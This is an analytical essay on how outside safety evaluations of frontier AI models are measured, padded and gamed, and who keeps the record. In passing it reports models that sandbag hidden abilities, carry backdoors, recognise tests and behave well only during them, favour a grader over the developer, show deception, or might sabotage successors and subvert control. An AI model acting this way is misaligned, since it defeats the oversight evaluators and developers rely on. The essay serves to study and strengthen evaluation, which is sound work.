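The easiest way to inflate the figure is to log hours spent on an early checkpoint or on general work such as maintaining software. Separate totals for each version would expose the hours spent on an early checkpoint, but not the general work. A developer that pays its evaluators could also buy more hours. At an invented rate of $150 an hour, 80 unnecessary hours would cost $12,000, which is trivial for a frontier developer but much more than the cost of adding an idle day to the testing period. For comparison, Brundage and colleagues estimate, with great uncertainty, that a basic audit lasting from a few weeks to a few months would cost $300,000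 to $600,000. Skilled evaluators are also scarce, and those who care about their work would probably object to wasting two weeks.

A low number of evaluator-hours can also be misleading, because an evaluator that has automated its tests may do more in 20 hours than another does in 100. This is a good reason to publish the computing used as well, which is usually measured in tokens. The developer has usage logs and the evaluator can keep its own, so each can check the other's total, which they can't do with evaluator-hours.

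Raw token totals are cheap to inflate. AISI's hacking tests cost about $10 per attempt with a limit of 50 million tokens, so 20 pointless repeats could use up to a billion tokens for about $200. Evaluators could also choose tests on which extra computing makes no difference, such as the medical questions on which every model's scores levelled off early. Readers would learn more from the budget for each attempt, the number of attempts and whether scores were still rising when the budget ran out.

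Developers could also publish, with almost no effort, the usage limit they imposed on evaluators. Brundage and colleagues say that auditors need "permissive rate limits" and enough computing power to repeat tests and run them in parallel. If an evaluator spent half of its time waiting for a limit to reset, the waiting would show in its logs but might not show in its time sheets.

### A test plan fixed in advance

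Hours and tokens measure effort, but they don't show whether evaluators finished what they set out to do. For that, an evaluator could write down its tests before it receives the model, including the number of attempts and the computing budget for each. After release, it would report

completion = planned tests finished on the final version ÷ all planned tests

The evaluator holds the plan and the results. To prove that it did not shorten the plan later, it can file a hash of the plan with someone else on the first day and publish the plan itself afterwards. Because the plan stays private until then, the developer can't see the tests in advance and train the model to pass them.

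Apollo declined to assess Claude Opus 4.6 formally. If it had filed a plan for the model, the share completed would probably have been close to zero. Readers would have learned much more from that figure than from the 12 days between Apollo's first checkpoint and the launch.

The obvious way to game this measure is to write a short, easy plan, which also saves work. An evaluator that wants to be invited back might do this even if the developer doesn't ask. Publishing the plan lets other experts judge whether it was too easy, although the evaluator might have to leave out details that would help an attacker. Requiring every evaluator to include certain tests would set a minimum, but developers would then prepare for exactly those tests.

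A fixed plan can also make testing worse. Dropping faulty tasks, as METR did with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, improves the results but would lower a strict completion figure. A tester who notices strange behaviour on the first day should drop a routine test and investigate. The plan should therefore allow changes if the evaluator gives a reason. A report of "12 of 20 planned tests, four dropped as faulty, three added" would be more informative than "60% completed".

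### How deeply evaluators can look

Two evaluators who spend the same number of hours on the same model version may learn very different amounts if one can only send it questions and the other can retrain it. Charnock and colleagues sort access into three levels, each including everything in the level below.

| Level | What evaluators can do with the model | What the developer tells them | Time |
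|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Send it questions, read its answers and raw reasoning, try earlier checkpoints and versions that don't refuse, and switch filters off | The system prompt, how the safeguards work and perform, broad topics in the training data, and statements about internal tests | At least 20 business days |
| AL2 | Fine-tune it, control how it chooses words, and see the probability of each token and the filters' responses | Details of its tools and settings, and how the developer ran its own tests | At least 20 business days |
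| AL3 | Inspect and change its internal activity, and fine-tune it towards any objective they choose | A detailed breakdown of the training data, and full reports and transcripts of internal tests | More than 20 business days |

They suggest AL1 for minor updates and low-risk models, AL2 for large jumps in ability, and AL3 for still larger jumps or when the release decision depends on the results. In January 2026 they thought frontier companies could easily offer AL2, but that no outside evaluator had yet tried full AL3 model access on a closed model.

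Most of the tests with published dates lasted less than 20 business days, so on a strict reading they don't even reach AL1. If the level were published as a single grade, an evaluator that could fine-tune a model for ten days would get no credit for its unusually deep access. Charnock and colleagues say that companies need not offer the same level in every respect, so it would make more sense to publish the level's three parts separately.

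Both sides know what access the developer gave, and an evaluator can usually confirm it if its contract allows. The easiest way for a developer to game the access level is to grant deep access too late for anyone to use it, for example by switching on fine-tuning the day before release. It could also give evaluators AL2 access to a weak checkpoint and only AL1 access to the final version. Charnock and colleagues warn that a model may change a lot during the 20 days. Giving real access is much more expensive, because the developer has to protect its trade secrets and assign staff to supervise.

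Time and depth work better together than either does alone. The earlier toy model can show this if d is how much faster evaluators find a flaw with deeper access.

chance of finding the flaw = 1 − exp(−k × d × effective hours)

With d = 1, the original 44.8 effective hours give a 59% chance. If fine-tuning doubles the speed, so that d = 2, the chance rises to 83%, as it would with twice as many hours. Doubling both has the same effect as quadrupling the hours and raises the chance to 97%. But if d is zero because evaluators cannot detect a particular flaw just by asking questions, more time will not help. Charnock and colleagues give the example of backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave. These are very hard to find from the outside, even for evaluators who have all the training data.

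*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* provides some evidence of this kind of flaw. Clever prompts did not reliably reveal the abilities its models were hiding, but training consistently did. An evaluator limited to prompts could therefore spend a month on such a model and still underestimate its abilities. Training sometimes improved ordinary models' performance too, so a jump in scores did not prove that a model had been hiding anything.

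Deep access also takes time to set up, so it adds little in a short test. Suppose an evaluator needs eight hours to prepare for fine-tuning and then works twice as fast. If it has 16 hours with the final version, it does 16 hours' worth of work in the eight left after preparation, so it gains nothing. If it has 80 hours, it does 144 hours' worth in the remaining 72, and the chance of finding the flaw rises from 80% to 94%.

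### The measures applied to one release

To compare the measures, suppose one evaluator in the invented release works eight hours, uses 50 million tokens and finishes three of the 20 planned tests each day. It does different tests on checkpoint B and the final version, and the developer provides the model access and information required for AL1. Each row after the first changes one thing. Figures in brackets are for the final version only.

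| What happens | Access period | Final-version time | Evaluator-hours | Tokens (millions) | Plan finished on final version | Access level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original release | 28 days | 2 days | 80 (16) | 500 (100) | 6 of 20 | AL1 |
| The developer shares A 28 days earlier, with no extra tests | 56 days | 2 days | 80 (16) | 500 (100) | 6 of 20 | AL1 |
| The developer shares A 7 days earlier, and testing A uses up the final version's two days | 35 days | 2 days | 80 (0) | 500 (0) | 0 of 20 | AL1 |
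| The developer adds up overlapping access | 38 days | 2 days | 80 (16) | 500 (100) | 6 of 20 | AL1 |
| Usage limits halve the work done each hour | 28 days | 2 days | 80 (16) | 250 (50) | 3 of 20 | AL1 |
| The developer holds the final version for 28 idle days | 56 days | 30 days | 80 (16) | 500 (100) | 6 of 20 | AL1 |
| The final version is B plus an adapter, and the developer hashes only the main weights | 28 days | 8 days | 80 (40) | 500 (250) | 15 of 20 | AL1 |

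The first row alone reveals idle time, since 80 hours of work by one person do not fill 28 days. Final-version time reveals overlapping periods and a checkpoint shared early, because it stays at two days while the reported period grows. It does not reveal usage limits or idle days after the final version arrives.

If a developer holds a model back only to make testing look longer, final-version time rises to 30 days but evaluator-hours on the final version stay at 16. Total evaluator-hours across all versions would not show the damage in the third row, where the evaluator works just as long but never tests the finished model. Hours also don't reflect usage limits, because time spent waiting for a slow connection still counts as work. Tokens and plan completion do reflect those limits, although a reader would need a similar release for comparison to realise that three tests or 250 million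 tokens was low.

The access level is the same in every row, so it doesn't reveal padding. It can even make padded testing look adequate, because 20 business days with a weak checkpoint may be enough to meet the level's time requirement. It is still worth publishing, because the other measures cannot show that an evaluator was limited to asking questions.

The last row is the most troubling because the developer makes four measures look better at once by hashing only the main weights, although the evaluator had the real final version for just two days. A complete list of components would return all four figures to their earlier values. Any standard that uses these measures should therefore define the final version carefully before it sets any targets.

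### Several measures or a checklist

Publishing several measures should make padding riskier. In the earlier calculation, adding 14 days stopped being worthwhile once the chance of exposure passed about 11%. Padding would still be worthwhile if one published measure gave outsiders a 10% chance of noticing it, but not if five measures each gave an independent 10% chance, because the combined chance would be 41%.

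The real figure would be lower because, as the adapter example shows, one trick can defeat several measures. The measures protect best when different people hold the records, so combining a final-version time from the developer with hours from the evaluator's own time sheets is better than using two figures from the developer.

A stronger reason to combine measures is that they are harder to inflate together with little effort. A developer can lengthen its access period by providing an old checkpoint and raise its token count with $200 of pointless tests. To raise final-version time, evaluator-hours on that version and plan completion together, it would have to give evaluators the finished model and let them work on it. Even if it did this only to improve its figures, most of the work would be useful testing, provided that the plan was serious.

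The main objection is that people would start filling in the form instead of thinking about the risks. Brundage and colleagues worry that auditing could turn into a "checkbox exercise". *What information should AI evaluators share?*, which Canada's industry department (ISED) posted on behalf of a network of government evaluators, warns that overly rigid reporting could encourage gaming. ISED still wants evaluators to disclose the model's version, settings and system prompts.

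I think the objection is strongest when a checklist directs attention to the wrong model. A company could publish excellent figures for its best-known product while a riskier internal model had no outside testing, a mistake that Brundage and colleagues call "portfolio blindness". Measures tied to the final version could also discourage useful work on earlier ones. MINT Research describes Apollo's argument that scheming may appear partway through training but no longer be visible by the final checkpoint. In one of Apollo's test scenarios, a late checkpoint from an OpenAI training run favored its grader over the developer's wishes 87% of the time, compared with 40% for an earlier one. An evaluator that tested only the last version would have missed that change.

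Gaming would do less damage if standards asked for the raw figures, listed separately for each checkpoint, and set no pass mark or combined score. Evaluators could then get credit for useful early work, and developers would have no threshold to barely clear. Evaluators should also be free to add a few sentences about what the figures don't show, such as a usage limit that delayed them by three days.

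If developers and evaluators would agree to only two extra figures, the best pair is probably evaluator-hours on the final version and the share of the test plan completed on that version. The evaluator supplies both, and a developer could not raise either just by waiting. A weak evaluator with an easy plan would still score well on both.

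## Measures of results, and who keeps the record

Hours worked and tests completed show how much work evaluators did, but not whether the released model is safer as a result. Four other measures are better evidence of that: how often testing changes or stops a release, how accurately testers predict a model's behaviour, how many serious problems appear only after release, and how many deliberately planted flaws testers find. A developer can't improve any of these just by sharing a checkpoint earlier. But someone has to decide what counts towards each measure, so their reliability depends on who keeps the record.

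### Releases that testing changes or stops

In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said that the model fell short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). The Wall Street Journal reported that the model showed more deception and trouble keeping to authorised tasks. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November.

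A cancelled launch is hard to fake because it costs the company sales. It is therefore much better evidence than a long access period that tests can influence a decision. It is weaker evidence that outside tests can, since OpenAI's own tests led to this cancellation. Outsiders also can't tell how many sales the company gave up. If GPT-6.2 Astra was already well advanced in September, skipping a version may have lost it fairly few.

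Smaller changes are easier to stage. A developer could leave an easily repaired fault in the version it gives evaluators, wait for them to find it, and then announce that testing had improved the model. The evaluators would confirm this in good faith. SecureBio's discovery that a variant of GPT-6.2 Astra would help users evade DNA screening doesn't look staged, because few companies would invite such an embarrassing result. But both cases would add equally to a count of changes made after testing.

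The count can also mislead when nobody is gaming it. Suppose a careful developer and a careless one each train 200 models. Ten of the careful developer's models have a serious flaw, and its tests catch nine of them. The careless developer has 50 flawed models, and its tests catch only 20. The careless developer looks better on this measure because it stopped more than twice as many releases, but it released 30 flawed models while the careful one released one.

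Readers would learn more from a short record of each change that lists the fault, the test that revealed it, and whether an evaluator tested the fix. If a developer shelved a release, readers would also want to know whether its next model passed the same tests, because the developer could otherwise change the tests instead of the model.

### Predictions made before release

Testers who understand a model should be able to predict what it will do. In its November 2025 report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR predicted the length of task that OpenAI's models would be able to complete half of the time by April 2026. It estimated how fast that length was growing and projected the growth forward by about six months. To get a cautious upper limit, it used the 97.5th percentile of its simulations and allowed for models that OpenAI might already be using internally. The result was 13 hours 25 minutes. METR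 thought that a model below 20 hours was unlikely to cause the kinds of catastrophe it was studying.

GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in June 2026, two months after the forecast date, allows a rough check. Its estimated time was about 11 hours if cheating counts as failure, in line with the forecast, but more than 270 hours if cheating counts as success, about 20 times the forecast. Neither estimate was robust. The comparison still shows that forecasters need to decide in advance how they will measure the outcome.

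The easiest way to avoid a wrong forecast is to set the limit so high that nothing could exceed it. A scoring rule can discourage this by charging for caution as well as for error. For a forecast at the 97.5th percentile, the standard rule is

penalty = 0.975 × (result − forecast) if the result is higher

penalty = 0.025 × (forecast − result) if the result is lower

A forecaster minimizes its average penalty by giving the figure it believes has a 2.5% chance of being too low. If the true result was 11 hours, METR's forecast would get a penalty of about 0.06, while a forecast of 1,000 hours would get about 25. If the true result was 270 hours, METR's penalty would be about 250.

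A scoring rule does not stop a forecaster from choosing easy questions or publishing only the forecasts that came true. Filing every forecast before release prevents selective publication. Preventing the choice of easy questions is more difficult, because a new model often behaves much like the old one, and a forecast of "no change" then scores well. OpenAI's deployment simulation, for example, did no better overall on GPT-5.4 than a forecast of no change. If a forecast concerns how often a model misbehaves in private conversations, the developer may also be the only party that can see the outcome.

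### Problems found only after release

Software companies often measure testing by the share of known faults that they found before a product went on sale. The same calculation for an AI model would be

share caught = problems found before release ÷ all problems found by a fixed date afterwards

If testers found 18 serious problems before release and users found two more in the next 90 days, testers would have caught 90% of the problems found. The fixed period matters because a company that reports after a week will nearly always look better than one that reports after a year.

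This figure is easy to inflate. If the developer in the example also recorded 20 trivial faults as serious before release, the share would rise to 95% with no improvement in testing. To prevent this, an outside body would have to judge which faults are serious, preferably without knowing when each one was found.

The more harmful response would be to stop looking for problems after release. A developer will find more late problems if it monitors its models closely or has more users. The incidents that Anthropic's 24-hour check of Mythos Preview missed came to light before any public release, so the measure would count them as successes for pre-release testing. Counting from the start of internal use would be fairer, but outsiders rarely know that date.

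Some late problems are not the fault of earlier testing. UK AISI recommends testing at intervals throughout a model's life, including when its developer adds web search or lets customers fine-tune it, and when outside advances let users get more out of it. A flaw that appears only after such a change should lead to another test, but it would be unfair to count it against evaluators who tested the model before the change.

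### Flaws planted on purpose

Testers may find few faults in a model because it is safe or because it hides them. According to gentic.news' *The Hidden Challenge of AI Evaluation*, Apollo's preliminary tests of Claude Opus 4.6, run before it declined to assess the model formally, found no severe misalignment, but the model often remarked that someone might be testing it. Apollo Research (2026) warns that a model that recognises tests may behave well only during them.

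A clean result should be more reassuring the more likely the tests were to catch a problem. Suppose one model in five has a serious hidden flaw. If the tests would catch it 59% of the time, as in the original toy example, a clean result lowers the chance of a flaw from 20% to about 9%. If the model usually recognises the tests, so they would catch the flaw only 5% of the time, a clean result lowers the chance only to about 19%.

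Planting flaws is a way to estimate that detection rate. A team not involved in the evaluation trains known flaws into copies of a model, mixes those copies with unaltered ones and gives them all to the evaluators without labels. Without the unaltered copies, an evaluator that reported a flaw in every model would get a perfect score.

The results also give a rough estimate of how many real flaws remain:

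real flaws in total = real flaws found × (planted flaws ÷ planted flaws found)

If evaluators find 15 of 20 planted flaws and six real ones, the formula gives eight real flaws in total, so they have probably missed two. This assumes that real flaws are as easy to find as planted ones. If real flaws are half as likely to be found, the evaluators have missed about ten. With only 20 planted flaws, the true detection rate for planted flaws could plausibly be anywhere from about 50% to 90%.

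A developer that plants the flaws itself can make them obvious or hint at where to look. An evaluator could also prepare for familiar kinds of planted flaw and neglect unfamiliar real ones. Having an independent team plant the flaws would prevent the first problem, but the team would need permission to retrain the model, which few outsiders have. The flawed copies also need careful guarding.

OpenAI says that it and METR recently ran a related exercise, stress-testing a monitor that watches models at work, and have provisionally agreed to do so again (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*). Of the four measures, detection of planted flaws seems the most useful for judging evaluators, because someone knows the right answers in advance. It can't show whether a particular model is safe, so it works best alongside the findings for that model.

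### What developers report about themselves

A developer can describe its results on any of these measures favourably without lying. In a risk report published in August 2026, Anthropic said AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version was less definite. In it, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and considered this more likely to be too high than too low, but thought it plausible that the true figure exceeded two.

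METR, which read the private version, calculated that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Anthropic's wording was true, as is a statement that a 28-day access period lasted four weeks. In both cases, readers needed the underlying record to see what was left out.

A second disagreement was about a threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning about automated research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of mid-July was low, but thought those models might plausibly have crossed the threshold already. When a developer sets a threshold, gathers the evidence and judges whether its models have crossed it, small choices can all favor the same conclusion without anybody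 intending it.

METR (2026) had reviewed the same part of Anthropic's February report in the spring and was blunter, writing that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used its models, and METR thought the results provided little evidence about overall risk. It criticised the sample size, the wording and the coarse questions, and cited its own earlier research on how hard it is to get accurate answers to such surveys.

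### What evaluators can publish

These reviews show that an evaluator can publicly contradict a developer, but the developer usually has some control over what the evaluator publishes. METR opened its GPT-5 report by noting that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve it because it contained sensitive information. According to Longterm Wiki's *Details about METR’s evaluation of OpenAI GPT-5*, METR said at the time that no other report on its website had needed such approval. OpenAI had the same power over the later reports on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.6 Sol, so this seems to have become the usual practice between METR and OpenAI.

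Lucas Sato of METR later listed what METR had removed from the GPT-5 report: details of a checklist of assurances from OpenAI, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some background on the preliminary results. Sato said the removals did not affect the conclusions or the tone. There is no particular reason to doubt this, but an evaluator that expects a review may also soften its first draft, and a list of deletions would not show that.

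A developer can influence the record even more by deciding whether a report appears. METR let companies withdraw without public notice from its first round of broader risk assessments, a pilot that ran from February to March 2026. Suppose 20 companies joined such a scheme, evaluators found serious problems at six, and three of those six withdrew. Readers would see 17 reports, three of them bad, and would put the rate of serious problems at 18% when it was 30%. Readers cannot tell from the published reports whether any company withdrew. Announcing the participants at the start would solve most of this problem, though some companies might then refuse to join.

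Evaluators rarely work without a developer's cooperation. Of the 15 model evaluations on METR's list, METR did 12 in partnership with the developer. The other three covered Chinese models from DeepSeek and Qwen, whose weights anyone can download. METR also examines some models independently after release, but it cannot test an unreleased model without the company's permission.

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026), the writer SE Gyges argues that METR cannot be a meaningful check on Anthropic because it has too few staff, Anthropic could revoke any authority it has, and it has close social ties to the industry. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would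 normally have to step aside.

The objection about authority is hard to answer, because METR can criticise a release but can't stop one. The objection about social ties is weaker than it looks, since METR has publicly rejected one of Anthropic's arguments and questioned another. Friendly evaluators might still choose gentler questions, which outsiders would find hard to detect. METR also acknowledged in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) that its methods at the time would not withstand a developer that tried to game the review.

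### How an audit would differ

An evaluator investigates what a model can do or how risky it is. An auditor checks a company's statements against a standard, usually under rules about independence and with access to the original records. METR has said that its early work on GPT-4 and Claude was not an audit. To check testing times, an auditor could compare a developer's published dates with its usage logs, the evaluator's time sheets and the hashes of each model version. These are fairly ordinary checks, and the auditor could do them without judging how dangerous the model is.

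Auditing broader safety claims is much harder. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argues that companies' claims about losing control of AI are too vague for anyone to verify or disprove. Cotra would rather have outside investigators produce new evidence and publish as much of it as possible. Other scientists could then judge the evaluators too, making it harder for a company to get away with hiring a friendly one.

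Cotra's approach depends on companies agreeing to publish the evidence, but Apollo Research suggests that an independent party could examine a developer's sensitive internal records and report only its conclusion. This would make the developer's claims more credible without revealing secrets. Apollo also argues that outside specialists in scheming could spread their expertise across several companies. Companies are more likely to give evaluators access under Apollo's approach, but readers then have to trust the evaluators' judgement, which published evidence would let them check.

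Dates and hours reveal few commercial secrets, so the disagreement matters less for testing times than for training methods. A company has a weaker excuse for refusing to publish how many days an evaluator worked on the final version than for refusing to describe how it trained the model.

Auditors also need some independence from the companies that hire them. *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (AI Evaluator Forum, 2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, calls for evaluators to have full editorial control and for their payment not to depend on their findings. It also says that AI companies should not own or govern an evaluator or have other significant business with it, and that they should bring in several organisations and let them reveal where they disagree.

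### The case for testing earlier

Even independent evaluators may test too late to catch a failure. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final checkpoint could not have caught recent failures such as the break-in at Hugging Face, because those failures arose much earlier in development. Apollo wants outside evaluators to have the same access as a company's own employees.

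Apollo's first reason, which Hobbhahn has also given, is that a model can do harm while a company is still using it internally, for instance by sabotaging its successor. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures as much as on the model. For example, they depend on whether the company's monitors cover every use and how staff respond to alarms. Because models increasingly recognise tests, evaluators also need evidence from training and everyday use.

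Apollo has an interest in this conclusion, since it wants to be one of the embedded evaluators, and an embedded team might not have prevented the break-in. But the argument about timing is still strong, because testing a model after development ends can't prevent harm during development. Final-version tests are still needed to check what the public will receive, including late changes like those to GPT-6.2 Astra's refusals.

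A score that counted only time spent testing a model's final version could badly undervalue early work. Apollo's current pilot at OpenAI, for example, involves six people for four months, or up to 24 person-months. If they spent all of it on training checkpoints and internal use, OpenAI would get no credit for it. A developer that cared about the score would score higher by moving the same people to a finished model for a few weeks, even if they learned less there.

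Reporting testing time separately for each checkpoint would give credit for early work, but a developer could still pad the early figures by sending out a weak checkpoint. For those stages, which questions the evaluators answered matters more than the number of days. If a developer gets credit only when evaluators reach a conclusion about a checkpoint, it gains little by handing over an old one.

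In Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), the proposed design has evaluators confirm or refute specific safety claims by the developer. For OpenAI, Apollo will assess four:

- Training did not encourage models to subvert human control.
- Strong tests do not provoke subversion.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- Monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

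A developer could game this design by making claims that are easy to confirm. These four claims are fairly demanding, because a single clear attempt at subversion during internal use would refute the third. Evaluators could still fail to find such an attempt in the records OpenAI shows them, so a report should distinguish claims they confirmed from claims they only failed to refute.

Companies can also use the label "embedded evaluation" to look careful. Four months inside a company may include weeks of waiting for permissions or data, but a press release could still cite the full four months. Apollo itself warns that such arrangements may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on decisions. It would help to log what evaluators request, when they receive it and what the developer refuses.

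### The arrangements at Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026 Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators, such as METR, continuing access similar to an employee's. In the passage that Gyges quotes, their tasks include checking whether the company follows its safety practices, reporting incidents and helping to assess training as well as finished models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks, but this overstates the evaluators' power, since bank supervisors have legal authority and a bank cannot remove them.

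Two METR reviews from that autumn show how the terms differed between projects. The first, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), was based only on Anthropic's internal risk report, under an agreement that predated the new access. Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it, but it redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

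The second, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), drew on much more private information. Anthropic could redact anything non-public, but METR could say that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on it. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to protect information that could speed up other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, along with a table of what it could and could not discuss.

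So the review under the stricter terms appeared complete, while the one under the looser terms lost most of its best evidence. This is probably because deeper access reveals more secrets. The number of redactions is a poor measure of openness, because a developer could keep it at zero by showing evaluators nothing it would need to redact.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar pledge in September, and on 16 November the company signed agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI says the four organizations will get some of the resources its own researchers use, depending on what each assessment needs. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of partners but argues that this limited access falls short of what Altman promised.

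METR's part of the work covers OpenAI's largest run so far of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Within the limits of its agreed access, METR will set its own priorities and look for misbehaviour that OpenAI's tests and monitors missed. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work, which would fit poorly with the evaluators' open letter. Goodfire may be less dependent on OpenAI than this arrangement suggests, since it reportedly turned down an offer worth more than $5 billion to join the company.

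Apollo's terms are the most detailed. It will publish two reports, which will include the questions it could not assess. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from talking to staff only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo can tell readers when OpenAI declines to confirm something. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) describes the right to explain such limits as an essential part of the pilot.

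| Assessment | What evaluators worked from | Developer's control over publication | What evaluators could say about that control |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR on GPT-5, August 2025 | The model, its reasoning and background from OpenAI | OpenAI had to approve the report | That OpenAI had to approve it; METR later listed the redactions |
| METR on misalignment at Anthropic, October 2026 | Anthropic's internal risk report | Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part | That Anthropic made no redactions |
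| METR on research speed at Anthropic, November 2026 | A private risk report and much other private data | Anthropic could redact anything non-public | Whether it had, and whether the findings depended on the missing material |
| Apollo's pilot at OpenAI, from November 2026 | Selected models, checkpoints, training records and staff | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information and must confirm some staff accounts | How redactions affect the conclusions, and when OpenAI declined to confirm something |

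The last column matters most for detecting inflated testing times. Evaluators who are allowed to describe the limits on their work can tell readers that they had the final version for only two days, or that they spent a week waiting. Any agreement on outside testing should explicitly give them that right, since an honest developer loses almost nothing by granting it.

### Laws, pledges and staff

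None of these agreements would punish a developer that misled the public about its testing. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) comes closer to doing so. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes an approach that trusts companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, while giving government bodies powers to check what they say. New York and Illinois have since adopted similar frameworks.

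Under the act, a large developer that releases a new frontier model must publish a report summarising its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and how much outside evaluators took part. The developer need not state how many days the evaluators had or which version they tested. It may leave out trade secrets, but it must describe what it omitted and why, as far as secrecy allows, and keep the full text for five years. An investigator could therefore compare the published report with the original.

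SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how a developer manages it. A developer that invented testing days would probably break this rule. One that accurately reported a 28-day access period, but didn't mention that evaluators worked for only ten days, might not, because the act excuses statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. A shared definition of testing time would make that excuse harder to use.

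The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can bring a case. If a company thought it had a 10% chance of paying the maximum, the expected cost would be $100,000, which is tiny for a frontier developer. The damage to its reputation from a public finding that it had misled people would probably deter it more.

The federal government has relied on companies' promises. SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed a White House accord in September 2026 and agreed its first deadlines in December (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). By 31 December each company is to hire an external auditor, form an internal team to monitor model safety, and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 each should have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a meeting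 of an independent board committee that reviews compliance.

The pledges are voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract on the last day of the year and giving the auditor very little to examine. As with access periods, the start date is the one that is easy to check. A deadline for publishing the first audit, with a list of the records the auditor saw, would be harder to game.

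Employees may be the only people who know why a developer made a choice such as sharing a weak checkpoint five weeks before release. An outside auditor might never see the internal messages that explain it.

SB 53 protects employees who work on the risk of serious safety incidents if they report a substantial danger or a breach of the act to the authorities. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it. Padding a testing period would rarely be a substantial danger by itself, so an employee who reported it would probably have to argue that the company had published a misleading statement. The protection covers employees, so an embedded evaluator who works for another organisation would probably have to rely on that organisation's contract.

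Legal protection may not be enough to make people speak up. OpenAI's dismissal of three researchers is disputed, and a case like that can discourage colleagues from reporting concerns even if the company acted properly, because they may not know which account to believe. An employee who reports that a testing time was padded by a few days would gain little and might lose their career. Staff reports are therefore more likely to expose a dangerous release than an exaggerated testing time. The evaluator's own published dates are an easier and safer way to check testing times.
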